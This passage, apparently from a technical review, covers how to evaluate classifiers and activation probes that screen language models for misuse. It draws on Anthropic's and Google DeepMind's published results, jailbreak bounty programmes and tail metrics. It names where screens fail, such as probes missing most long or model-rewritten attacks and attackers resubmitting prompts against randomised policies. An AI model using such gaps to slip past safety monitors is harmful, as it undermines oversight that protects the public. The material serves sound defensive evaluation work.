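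Anthropic had previously guarded its models with separate classifiers, and running one of these could add about 25% to the cost of the main model. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a screen could reuse computation that the main model already performs. They trained each classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful part of the test set had about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had been trying to break an earlier system. The main candidates were:

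- a linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of the model's activations
- a copy of the main model's last layer, retrained as a classifier
- separate smaller models, with computing costs of 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the main model's.

The retrained layer scored about as well as the 25% model, with an illustrative compute overhead of about 4%. The best lightweight probe scored each token, smoothed the scores with a moving average and took the highest value. It performed between the 2% and 9% models and needed almost no extra compute. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate model, which fits the paper's explanation that averaging can dilute a small amount of harmful text in a long prompt.

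They also used the low-compute monitors as the first stage of a cascade, with the full-size classifier as the second. A cascade uses the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of harmless exchanges passed on. For example, if a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the full-size classifier and passes on 5% of harmless exchanges, the cascade uses 5.1% as much. Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage could cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing the cascade's log-space AUROC. Some cascades scored slightly higher than the full-size classifier alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the first removed more false flags than true ones.

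The partially retrained models had much higher validation loss (the average prediction error on prompts like those in training) than fully trained models with similar log-space AUROCs, so a developer who selected on loss would have rejected them. The study did not test attackers who deliberately targeted these monitors, so the ranking may change under attack.

At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, even perfect recall at an FPR of 0.1% gives a precision of only 9%. Log-space AUROC over this range therefore includes no thresholds at which most flags would be right. This limitation is less serious for Anthropic's test, because the harmless prompts included many that resembled harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect far fewer false positives on typical traffic, so an FPR of 0.1% in the test may correspond to a much lower one in use, though how much lower is unknown. An evaluator with easier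 test data should extend the range to lower FPRs.

Averaging over thresholds reduces noise, but extending the range to lower FPRs still requires more harmless cases. In a set of 2,000 harmless cases, only two score high enough to affect the curve below an FPR of 0.1%.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) adopted the same measure with the same limits, which makes results easier to compare, at least on the same test data. The limits need stating because scores depend on them. An older version from drug discovery, called logAUC in *Virtual screening of potentially endocrine-disrupting chemicals against nuclear receptors*, plots recall against the share of the library selected, from 0.1% to 100%. A third of its weight lies above 10%, where Screen B does well, so B would score about 0.44 instead of 0.19. A random ranking scores 0.145 on that version but about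 0.02 on Anthropic's.

### BEDROC

BEDROC, short for Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC, replaces the sharp cut-off with weights that decrease smoothly down the ranking. An active molecule at relative rank x, where 0 is the top of the list and 1 the bottom, gets a weight of e^(−αx). Here α is a tuning parameter, not the FPR limit in partial AUC. The analyst averages these weights over the active molecules, then rescales the average so the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1.

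*AANet* (2025), a virtual screening method, and *An accurate nucleic acid-small molecule docking framework via geometric deep learning* (2026) both set BEDROC's α to 80.5, so the top 2% of the list supplies 80% of the score. That range is sensible for a chemist, but the top 0.1% supplies only about 8% of the score. An evaluator of a misuse screen would need an α of about 1,600 for the top 0.1% to supply 80%. At an α of 80.5, Screen E scores 0.69 and Screen B scores 0.15, although an operator limited to an FPR of 0.1% would catch the same 10% of harm with either. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* also warns that BEDROC can misleadingly suggest improvement at the top of a list, and recommends the hit enrichment curve instead.

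BEDROC scores are also hard to compare between test sets, because a score that is evidence of skill on one can be consistent with luck on another. Zhao, Hevener and colleagues, in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening* (2009), simulated random rankings of 1,000 molecules with α set to 20. To beat 95% of random rankings, a method needed a score of 0.20 with 5 active molecules, 0.14 with 20 and 0.17 with 100.

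Zhao and colleagues also found a "seesaw effect", in which a measure that puts too much emphasis on the very top of the list has less statistical power to detect real improvements there. This applies to every summary in this section, because a narrower range is closer to what the operator does but leaves fewer cases to determine the result.

*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* uses the same point to defend AUC, arguing that AUC averaged over many systems estimates early enrichment better than measures designed for the purpose, because AUC uses all the data and averaged ROC curves tend to have a standard shape. It accepts that a single AUC may mislead. The argument is reasonable for a chemist who tests a docking program on dozens of proteins and wants to predict how it will do on the next one. But the operator of a misuse screen usually has one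 classifier and one stream of traffic, so an unusual ROC curve won't average out.

### Partial total gain

Total gain is the area between the predictiveness curve and the flat line at ρ. Sachs and Zhou proposed restricting it to part of the curve in 2013, along with a similar restriction of R-squared called partial explained variation. For the riskiest fraction f of traffic, partial total gain is

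pTG = [∫ from 1 − f to 1 of |r(y) − ρ| dy] / [f(1 − ρ)]

where r(y) is again the risk at position y. When the risks are calibrated and all of those in the tail are above ρ, the formula reduces to something much simpler:

1. Every difference is positive, so the absolute value has no effect. The numerator is the area under the curve in the tail minus ρf.
2. As before, the area under the curve in the tail equals f × precision.
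3. The numerator is therefore f × (precision − ρ), and dividing by f(1 − ρ) gives

pTG = (precision − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Precision equals ρ × recall / f, so for fixed f and ρ, partial total gain rises linearly with recall. Partial total gain in the top 0.1% of traffic is 0.074 for Screen A and 0.0098 for Screen B, almost the same as their precisions.

These values look low partly because the maximum is low. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful and the operator flags 1 in 1,000, even a perfect screen has a precision of 10%, so its partial total gain is about 0.1. Dividing a screen's partial total gain by this maximum gives (recall − f)/(1 − f), which is almost equal to recall because f is so small. Partial total gain also varies with prevalence, and Screen A's would rise from 0.074 to 0.44 if harm were ten times as common.

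Another problem is that too wide a range inflates partial total gain. Below Screen A's threshold, risk is 0.002%, which is less than ρ, but the absolute value counts the difference as a positive gain. Partial total gain over A's top tenth is therefore 22% higher than the precision formula implies. The R function *ptg.predcurve* (2019) takes a lower and an upper limit and returns the unrestricted total gain when both are 0.5. It thus appears to add the gains at the low-risk and high-risk ends, so an analyst interested only in flagged traffic would have to exclude the low end.

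Partial explained variation uses squared differences from ρ, so it ranks Screen D above Screen C, as R-squared does. When it is scaled so that a tail where harm is certain scores 1, D scores 0.0100 and C scores 0.0064. Partial total gain is 0.080 for C and 0.010 for D, consistent with the eightfold difference in harm caught.

### When the fitted risks are wrong

All of this assumes that the risks are calibrated, and a drug discovery study shows what can happen when they aren't. Empereur-mot, Guillemain and colleagues (2015), in *Predictiveness curves in virtual screening*, introduced the predictiveness curve and partial total gain to drug discovery. They argued that rank-based measures, such as AUC and enrichment, don't measure how far apart the scores are, and that chemists need this information to choose a score threshold for future screens.

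They tested Surflex-dock, ICM and Autodock Vina, three docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule binds to a protein. The benchmark covered 39 protein targets and had 36 decoys (molecules presumed inactive) for each active molecule. For each program and target, they fitted a logistic regression of activity on the docking score and drew the predictiveness curve from the fitted probabilities.

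One target was the retinoid X receptor (RXR), with 20 active molecules among 770. The top 2% of each ranking contained 16 molecules, and we can calculate from the enrichment factors how many of those were active. The last row of the table gives the precision calculated from those counts.

| | Surflex-dock | ICM | Autodock Vina |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.907 | 0.812 | 0.944 |
| Enrichment factor, top 2% | 16.8 | 24.1 | 26.5 |
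| Active molecules in the top 16 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Partial total gain, as reported | 0.308 | 0.026 | 0.653 |
| Partial total gain, from the counts | 0.423 | 0.615 | 0.679 |

ICM found ten active molecules in its top 16, a precision of 62.5%, yet its reported partial total gain was close to zero, at 0.026. That value means that the fitted probabilities in the top 2% averaged only about 5%, so it reflects the logistic model rather than ICM's ranking. A logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of activity change at a constant rate with the score, and a few molecules with extreme scores can flatten the fitted slope for all the others. Empereur-mot and colleagues concluded instead that ICM's score differences did not reflect activity on this target, and that a threshold based on them would not be relevant for finding new active molecules. Sixteen molecules are too few to separate ICM from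 the other two programs with confidence, but a true precision of 5% would almost never produce ten active molecules out of 16.

Partial total gain can also overstate the share of actives among the selected molecules. On another target, SAHH, the threshold chosen for Surflex-dock selected 13 molecules, none of them active, yet the reported partial total gain was 0.200, which corresponds to an average fitted probability of about 22%.

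These failures cast doubt on the study's broader finding that, for 59 of the 117 program-target pairs, the curves suggested no useful link between score and activity. ICM on RXR was one of the 59, and in other pairs too the model may have fitted badly even though the ranking was good.

The same thing can happen with a misuse classifier whose raw scores look like probabilities. Screen A's partial total gain in the flagged tail is 0.074, but it would be 1 if the screen output 1 for every flagged exchange, and 0.0009 if it output 0.001 for every one. An evaluator should therefore compare the average stated risk in the tail with the precision estimated from counts of harmful and harmless cases, corrected for prevalence. If the two match, partial total gain adds nothing to precision, and if they differ, it describes the model's stated probabilities rather than how much harm the screen catches.

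Raw scores can still be useful for ranking, since recall, partial AUC, log-space AUROC, enrichment and BEDROC stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of cases. These metrics are therefore safer for comparing classifiers from different developers, whose scores rarely have the same meaning.

### What each summary depends on

In the table, "barely" means that prevalence has almost no effect as long as flags greatly outnumber harmful exchanges. The entry for partial total gain assumes that all risks in the tail are above ρ. None of these summaries accounts for the damage done by a false flag. Including it requires a measure such as net benefit.

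| Summary | Prevalence | Calibration | Recall | Order within the tail | Choice of cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at a fixed FPR | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, the FPR |
| Proportion of cases followed | Barely | No | Yes | No | Yes, the flag rate |
| Proportion needed to follow | Barely | No | Fixed in advance | No | Yes, the recall target |
| Enrichment factor | Barely | No | Yes | No | Yes, the flag rate |
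| Partial AUC | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, the highest FPR |
| Log-space AUROC | No | No | Yes | Yes, above the lower limit | Yes, both limits |
| BEDROC | Barely | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, through α |
| Partial total gain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, the flag rate |
| Partial explained variation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the flag rate |
| Standardised partial U, from ranks | Barely | No | No | Yes | Yes, the range |

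## How developers evaluate the screens they deploy

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a detailed evaluation of misuse screens in January 2026. Anthropic fixed the share of ordinary conversations that a screen could flag, then compared how many attacks got through. Google DeepMind set a threshold for each screen and combined its error rates on nine kinds of test data into a weighted average. Both companies evaluated screens at thresholds where they might actually run instead of ranking their main candidates by AUC, so good performance in the middle of the ROC curve could not make up for poor performance in the tail.

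Researchers use AUC and its variants earlier, when they compare designs. Anthropic's 2025 comparison of inexpensive monitors used log-space AUROC, and Google DeepMind used ordinary AUC to test its designs on unrelated public data. Measuring performance at a fixed threshold avoids the problem with AUC, but the result depends heavily on which cases the developer tests.

### Fixing the flag rate and counting missed attacks

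*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, in which one classifier screens the user's prompt and another screens the model's answer as the model writes it. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 estimated hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a method of attack that works on most forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

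The number of missed attacks means little without the flag rate. In a sample of the testers' prompts, about 14% drew a harmful answer from the model with only its own safety training, compared with 0.5% when both classifiers were running. The classifiers therefore stopped roughly 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but that recall is much less impressive at a flag rate of 44% than it would be at a low one.

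For a later version aimed at chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues set three limits on false positives. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and, within these limits, kept the pair with the highest true positive rate on a set of attacks. The system could flag at most 5% of single-turn queries from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. It could raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's multi-turn queries and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

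The guarded model refused more than 95% of held-out attacks, up from 14% without the classifiers. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference of only 19 conversations, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic replaced these limits with a single, much stricter one, setting each screen's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat. It then compared the screens on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these testers had contributed training data. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer was harmful and the screen never flagged it.

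If almost all of WildChat is harmless, refusing 0.1% of it means an FPR of about 0.1%, so the comparison is close to recall at a fixed FPR. The one difference is that an attack that gets past the screen but receives a useless answer does not count as a success, so the attack success rate can understate how much the screen misses.

By this measure, a linear probe that read activations from every layer of the guarded model did well, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. It beat a small separate classifier and nearly matched one about three times as large. Combining the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone. Anthropic chose the weights for each combination using the test set, which inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights did almost as well for this pair.

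The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. All three screens refused 0.1% of WildChat, so an evaluator who looked only at WildChat would have missed this difference.

### From a benchmark to production traffic

In the system Anthropic built for production, a probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score crosses a threshold, a second classifier scores the exchange too, and a weighted sum of the two scores decides the outcome. Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

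In an earlier two-stage cascade, Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal attack exercises and accepted the resulting workload of about 10% of traffic, as in the proportion needed to follow. For the second stage, it fixed the flag rate at 0.1% of WildChat and accepted the resulting recall, as in the proportion of cases followed. The difference makes sense because a false flag at the first stage only uses some extra computation, while the second stage never sees an attack that the first one misses.

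A flag rate is easy to measure because it requires no labels, and it limits two other rates. False flags are a subset of all flags, so a flag rate of 0.05% means an FPR of at most about 0.05%. Precision cannot exceed prevalence divided by the flag rate. At a 0.05% flag rate, a million exchanges produce 500 flags, so precision is at most 20% if 100 of the exchanges are harmful and at most 2% if 10 are.

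But the flag rate gives almost no information about recall. Suppose the 500 flags include all 100 harmful exchanges, and the screen then starts missing all of them. The flag rate falls from 0.05% to 0.04%, which an operator could easily attribute to a change in traffic.

Anthropic compared the production system with three others. "Last generation" in the table is Anthropic's own implementation of the older design, which has separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The single classifier reads the answer together with the prompt.

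| | Last generation | Single classifier | Two-stage cascade | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, relative to last generation | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Refusals in production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |

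Two screens set to refuse the same share of a benchmark may refuse different shares of production traffic. Anthropic set both the last-generation system and the single classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production one refused almost twice as much as the other.

The production system also does not have the lowest refusal rate in the table. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' paper, a fall of 87%. The fall is about 32% when compared with Anthropic's own implementation of the older design. Compute fell by more than 96%, which is a much clearer gain.

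### Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts

Measuring recall on a fixed test set assumes that attacks are random draws from some population. Real attackers look for whatever the screen misses, and once they find a gap they can use it repeatedly. A screen with 99% recall on old attacks may still have a weakness that attackers can exploit nearly every time. AUC and the tail indices share this limitation because they also average over a given set of harmful cases.

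Anthropic therefore also counted how often people found such weaknesses. It offered testers up to $35,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would, according to a grading rubric. Because some systems received much more testing than others, Anthropic divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries testers submitted to get a discovery rate.

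The production system has the lowest discovery rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability. Treating discoveries as random events gives a 95% interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries for the production system and 0.010 to 0.032 for the last generation. If the two systems were equally robust, there would be a 15% chance that the production system had at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities. The evidence that the newer designs as a group are better is somewhat stronger. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and if robustness were equal, a split at least this favourable to them would occur only about 4.5% of the time.

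Even these calculations assume that the tests were equally hard, which they were not. Before testing the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards to favour attacks that got more questions answered, and gave testers sample questions with grading rubrics. The extra help should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, but the new questions may have been harder. The production system also refuses about 40% more traffic than the cascade, so some of its apparent advantage could come from a stricter policy rather than better discrimination.

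Query counts are an imperfect measure of effort too, since one tester may think for a day before submitting anything while another submits hundreds of small variations. Anthropic also reports how long testers worked. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to develop. On the last-generation system, testers found four attacks that answered all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one such attack on the single classifier, after 100 hours.

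No participant in the reward programme found an attack that got all eight questions answered despite the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A count of zero depends on who was looking and for how long, so it is much weaker evidence about adaptive attacks than a low miss rate on a large sample would be about ordinary, non-adaptive misuse.

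### Nine error rates for one screen

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers requests for help with cyberattacks. Security professionals ask many legitimate questions that look like attacks, so a single FPR would hide differences between kinds of harmless requests. The study uses four kinds of harmless test data. The first is ordinary short prompts, which in the test set are all coding requests. The next two, short security questions and longer conversations that never turn malicious, are hard negatives. The fourth is ordinary requests embedded in code, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

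The harmful data include short, long and multi-turn attacks, short attacks altered by known jailbreak methods, and attacks that a language model rewrote as part of a story. The table shows four of the screens. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a language model that reads the prompt and gives a verdict. The other three are probes on the activations of the model they protect. The linear probe averages a score over all tokens. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. The selected probe, which the researchers chose for further experiments, calculates a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

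| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Attention probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless cases flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 1.23% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Short hard negatives | 14.09% | 6.71% | 10.07% | 11.41% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 19.67% | 11.48% | 3.28% | 8.20% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
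| Short | 8.58% | 8.58% | 9.98% | 13.69% |
| Long | 6.06% | 3.03% | 87.88% | 99.13% |
| Multi-turn | 13.51% | 26.25% | 35.91% | 63.32% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.74% | 2.41% | 2.40% | 70.48% |
| Rewritten by a model | 20.65% | 42.46% | 43.39% | 47.56% |
| **Weighted test error** | 2.04% | 2.64% | 3.53% | 6.18% |

Flash flags short hard negatives about 47 times as often as ordinary short prompts, so its FPR on a mix of the two depends mainly on their proportions. Even the rate on ordinary short prompts is high for a screen that blocks users. If 1 in 10,000 short prompts were an attack and the rest were ordinary, about 3% of the prompts Flash flagged would be attacks.

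The attention probe does respectably on most rows but misses 87.88% of long attacks. It also flags none of the long harmless prompts, so its threshold, which the researchers set on short prompts, may be too high for long ones. If so, the probe might still rank most long attacks above most long harmless prompts, and its AUC on long prompts could be high despite the miss rate at the deployed threshold. Training the same kind of probe on long prompts cut the miss rate to 1.34% but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

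Developers could not have predicted this failure from the study's AUC results. The attention probe ranked at or near the top on a dozen public data sets on subjects such as ethics and news, with a median AUC of about 0.98, but those tests used a different underlying model and did not involve a shift from short training texts to very long test texts. A tail index on the same data would probably have missed the problem too. The monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* is a clearer case of poor tail performance that AUC does not reveal, because it missed its recall target despite a high AUC on the same data set.

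The table's rates for hard negatives are imprecise. Nearly all of the published percentages for them correspond to whole numbers out of 149 for short prompts and 61 for conversations, which suggests samples of those sizes. If so, Flash's rate on hard negatives could be anywhere from 9% to 21% for short prompts and from 12% to 31% for conversations. The test set has far more ordinary short prompts, 33,132, which is enough to measure a rate of 0.3% closely.

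### How the weights choose the winner

The researchers combined these rates into one number by weighting false positives on ordinary traffic by 50, missed attacks by 5 and false positives on hard negatives by 2. Flagging one more percentage point of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as missing ten more points of attacks or flagging 25 more points of hard negatives. They justified these weights by saying that real attacks are rare and that they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary prompt.

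They set each probe's threshold by minimising the same weighted error on validation data, which contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The weights there are 10 to 1 against false positives. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, these weights imply that missing one attack is about 1,000 times as bad as flagging one harmless prompt. A reader who sees the weights but not the prevalence could easily conclude that the researchers cared less about missed attacks than about false alarms.

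The weights also determine which screen comes first. An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, Flash falls from first place to eighth, and the selected probe comes second. Flash's error rates stay the same because it gives a verdict without an adjustable score. The probes' thresholds change, so the selected probe would miss 16.71% of short attacks instead of 8.58%, and 69.61% of rewritten attacks instead of 42.46%. The researchers raised the weight because they found the miss rates too high.

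This correction seems reasonable, but the weighted error then partly reflects the researchers' judgement about which results are acceptable. AUC avoids that choice by averaging over all thresholds, which implicitly applies weights that nobody chose for the task. Publishing the nine separate rates is more useful than either, because operators with different priorities can apply their own weights at the published thresholds.

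### When to ask a second screen

The researchers also combined the selected probe with Flash in a cascade. Flash receives only the prompts to which the probe gives middling scores, as the slower judge does in *CT0*. The best combination had a lower test error than either screen alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. For this combination, the study reports the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in its main results but about 3% in an appendix.

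Sending Flash more prompts than this increased the error. This could happen if the probe's most confident verdicts are more reliable than Flash's on the same prompts. An evaluator who assumed the more expensive model was always right would have missed this.

To find the best trade-off between cost and error, the researchers started with a policy that sends every prompt to Flash. They then had the probe decide more and more of the prompts at the bottom and top of its score range, always choosing the change that added the least error per call to Flash saved. Changes at one end do not affect the other, so the researchers could calculate a separate curve for each end and merge the two. An operator can reach a cost between those of two such policies by randomly assigning each prompt to one of them. Random assignment weakens security, however, because an attacker can keep resubmitting a prompt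 until it gets through. The policy with the lowest error does not need random assignment.

The differences between the cascades are less certain than the curves suggest. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the intervals for probes and Flash measure different things. A probe's interval shows how much its result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 versions from different random starting points and picked the best on validation data. Flash's interval shows the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of prompts. The probe's interval leaves out this uncertainty, although the probe was tested on the same small samples of hard negatives.

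### Figures in system cards and launch announcements

Developers also publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier misuse monitor. Fast classifiers first screen conversations for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity topics. If any classifier flags a conversation, a language model trained on OpenAI's policies determines whether to block the answer.

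OpenAI evaluates this monitor end to end on deliberately difficult cases: borderline or plausibly dangerous examples from production traffic, examples from its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI has not seen in production. This set is useful for testing whether the monitor recognises known dangers, but precision measured on it would not carry over to ordinary traffic. If existing monitors helped to find the production cases, the set would also contain too few of the cases those monitors miss, and measured recall would be higher than true recall.

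SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the complete safeguarded system. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. These figures combine the effect of the monitor with the model's own refusals, and also count answers that don't address the substance of the question, so they don't measure the recall and FPR of the monitor alone.

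If these figures are treated as rates for the whole system, the newer system's recall is about 17 points higher, but its FPR is 4.7% rather than 1%. If 1 in 100 such requests were harmful, the share of refusals that were correct would fall from 40% to 15%. Which system is better depends on whether the developer is more concerned about missing harmful requests or refusing legitimate biologists. An evaluator would need the recall of both systems at the same FPR to tell which one better separates harmful requests from legitimate ones.

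OpenAI also reports that, in attack exercises, four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. Its own searches found additional ones, for which it introduced mitigations. It estimates that one part of the automated testing used 200,000 GPU-hours. This gives some idea of the effort involved, but there is no obvious way to convert GPU-hours into the human queries that Anthropic counts.

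Anthropic's announcements for its Fable models mostly concern how often the safeguards intervene. When it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which is per exchange. If every session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would affect 1% of sessions, and 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges. This conversion is rough because real flags probably cluster in a few sessions. The consequences of a flag also differ, because Fable 5's safeguards pass the query to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

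Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut these biology-related switches by about 85% in its testing. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. It reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

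An 85% reduction benefits users with harmless requests. But a developer could achieve the same reduction by building a better classifier or by raising the threshold of the old one. To tell which happened, an evaluator would have to run both versions on the same attacks and compare their recall.

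## Collecting test data that represent the flagged tail

Recall and FPR describe only the cases an evaluator collected. To predict how a screen will perform on real traffic, the evaluator has to find harmful cases like those attackers send, weight each kind of harmless case by its share of traffic, and estimate prevalence separately. Even then, a test set of ordinary size has very few harmless cases in the flagged tail. The results also go out of date because attackers change their requests to get past the screen.

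### Where harmful cases come from

Harmful test examples can come from requests written by experts, red-team attacks on the system, and confirmed incidents in the operator's own traffic. Experts can cover dangers that nobody has tried yet, but their prompts may not resemble real ones. Confirmed incidents are real, but they include only misuse that someone noticed, often with the help of an earlier screening system.

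A large data set can contain few distinct requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* turned 918 expert-curated attacks into 17,108 jailbreak prompts, or about 19 versions of each. A screen that fails to recognise one request may miss most of its versions, so a confidence interval that treats the prompts as independent will be too narrow. Test prompts can also overlap with the training data. Of the study's 2,147 long attack prompts, 1,711 came from requests that also appeared in the short training data, which left 436 for a test without this overlap.

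Synthetic attacks may also contain cues that real ones lack. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, which has recorded runs of real agents. None ranked the AgentDojo sessions better than chance, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.52. One of these detectors had an AUC of 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, so the sessions were not too hard to classify. Within each benchmark, surface features such as the generator's templates or fixed attack strings separated the two classes. High recall on synthetic attacks may therefore show only that the screen recognises their generator. Testing on attacks from a different source would reveal this, but six of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included no such test.

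### Weighting harmless cases by their share of traffic

A random sample of traffic represents what the screen will process, but it contains few hard negatives. Testing on a set of hard negatives shows where the screen fails, though the failure rate on that set is much higher than the rate in real traffic.

Whether random or deliberately difficult benign cases better represent deployment depends on which cases reach the classifier. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tested methods for deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate family. One method wrongly matched 0.0% of random pairs but 3.2% of unrelated pairs that shared a key used for preliminary filtering. Because only pairs that pass this filter reach the matcher in deployment, the paper warns that testing on random pairs alone would give a precision "no practitioner will observe".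 Similarly, the second stage of a cascade receives only cases that the first stage has flagged. A screen that processes all traffic receives mostly ordinary requests, and for such cases *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends adjusting error rates measured on deliberately difficult benign cases to match the deployment's own traffic.

To make this adjustment, the evaluator divides harmless traffic into strata, measures the FPR in each, and takes a weighted average:

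overall FPR = w_1 × FPR_1 + w_2 × FPR_2 + …

Here w_k is the share of harmless traffic in stratum k. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an FPR of 14.09% on short hard negatives and 0.3% on ordinary short prompts. If hard negatives make up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall FPR is 0.01 × 14.09% + 0.99 × 0.3%, or about 0.44%. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its precision figures assume that 1 in 10,000 prompts is harmful and that the screen catches 91.4% of harmful prompts, as Flash did with short attacks.

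| Hard negatives as a share of harmless traffic | Overall FPR | Share of false flags from hard negatives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.31% | 4% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 0.44% | 32% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 0.99% | 71% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 98% | 0.13% |

The last row shows what an evaluator would conclude from an unweighted test set with equal numbers of both kinds. If the true share were 1%, that estimate would overstate the FPR by a factor of 16.

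The weights are fairly easy to estimate because sorting traffic by topic doesn't require judging whether each exchange is harmful. If 100 of 10,000 random exchanges are security questions, the 95% interval for their share runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Making sure that the hard negatives in the test set represent those security questions is harder. Experts who look for harmless requests that resemble attacks will probably find requests that are harder to classify than the average security question. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing the test cases at random from the security questions in traffic.

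A small stratum can also contribute much of the uncertainty in the overall FPR. When short hard negatives have a weight of 1%, the Gemini study's roughly 149 examples contribute about as much sampling error as its 33,132 ordinary prompts. The 95% interval for the overall FPR runs from roughly 0.36% to 0.52%, even if the weights are exactly right.

The same weights apply to the predictiveness curve, where the harmless share of each score bin becomes a weighted average over strata. AUC is also a weighted average. If a screen had an AUC of 0.80 against hard negatives and 0.99 against ordinary prompts, and hard negatives had a weight of 1%, its overall AUC would be 0.988. Hard negatives can therefore cause a third of the false flags while barely affecting AUC.

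Weighting is also a better way to correct for prevalence than discarding harmful cases until their share is realistic. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a test set with 2,000 harmless cases should contain about 0.2 harmful cases, so the evaluator can't match that prevalence by discarding harmful cases alone. Abbasi and colleagues instead put the assumed prevalence into the precision formula at each threshold, so they can use every harmful case at every prevalence.

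### How many harmless cases the tail needs

In the five-bin example, only 2 of the 2,000 harmless cases fell in the top bin. The estimated FPR is therefore 0.1%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.012% to 0.36%. At 60% recall and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, precision could be between about 1.6% and 33%. An operator might send every flag to a human reviewer if precision were 33%, but might look for a different screen if it were 1.6%.

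A result of zero false positives also leaves considerable uncertainty. If the true FPR is p, the chance that none of n harmless cases crosses the threshold is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. With 2,000 harmless cases and no false flags, the FPR could still be 0.15%. (A two-sided 95% interval puts the limit slightly higher, at about 3.7/n.)

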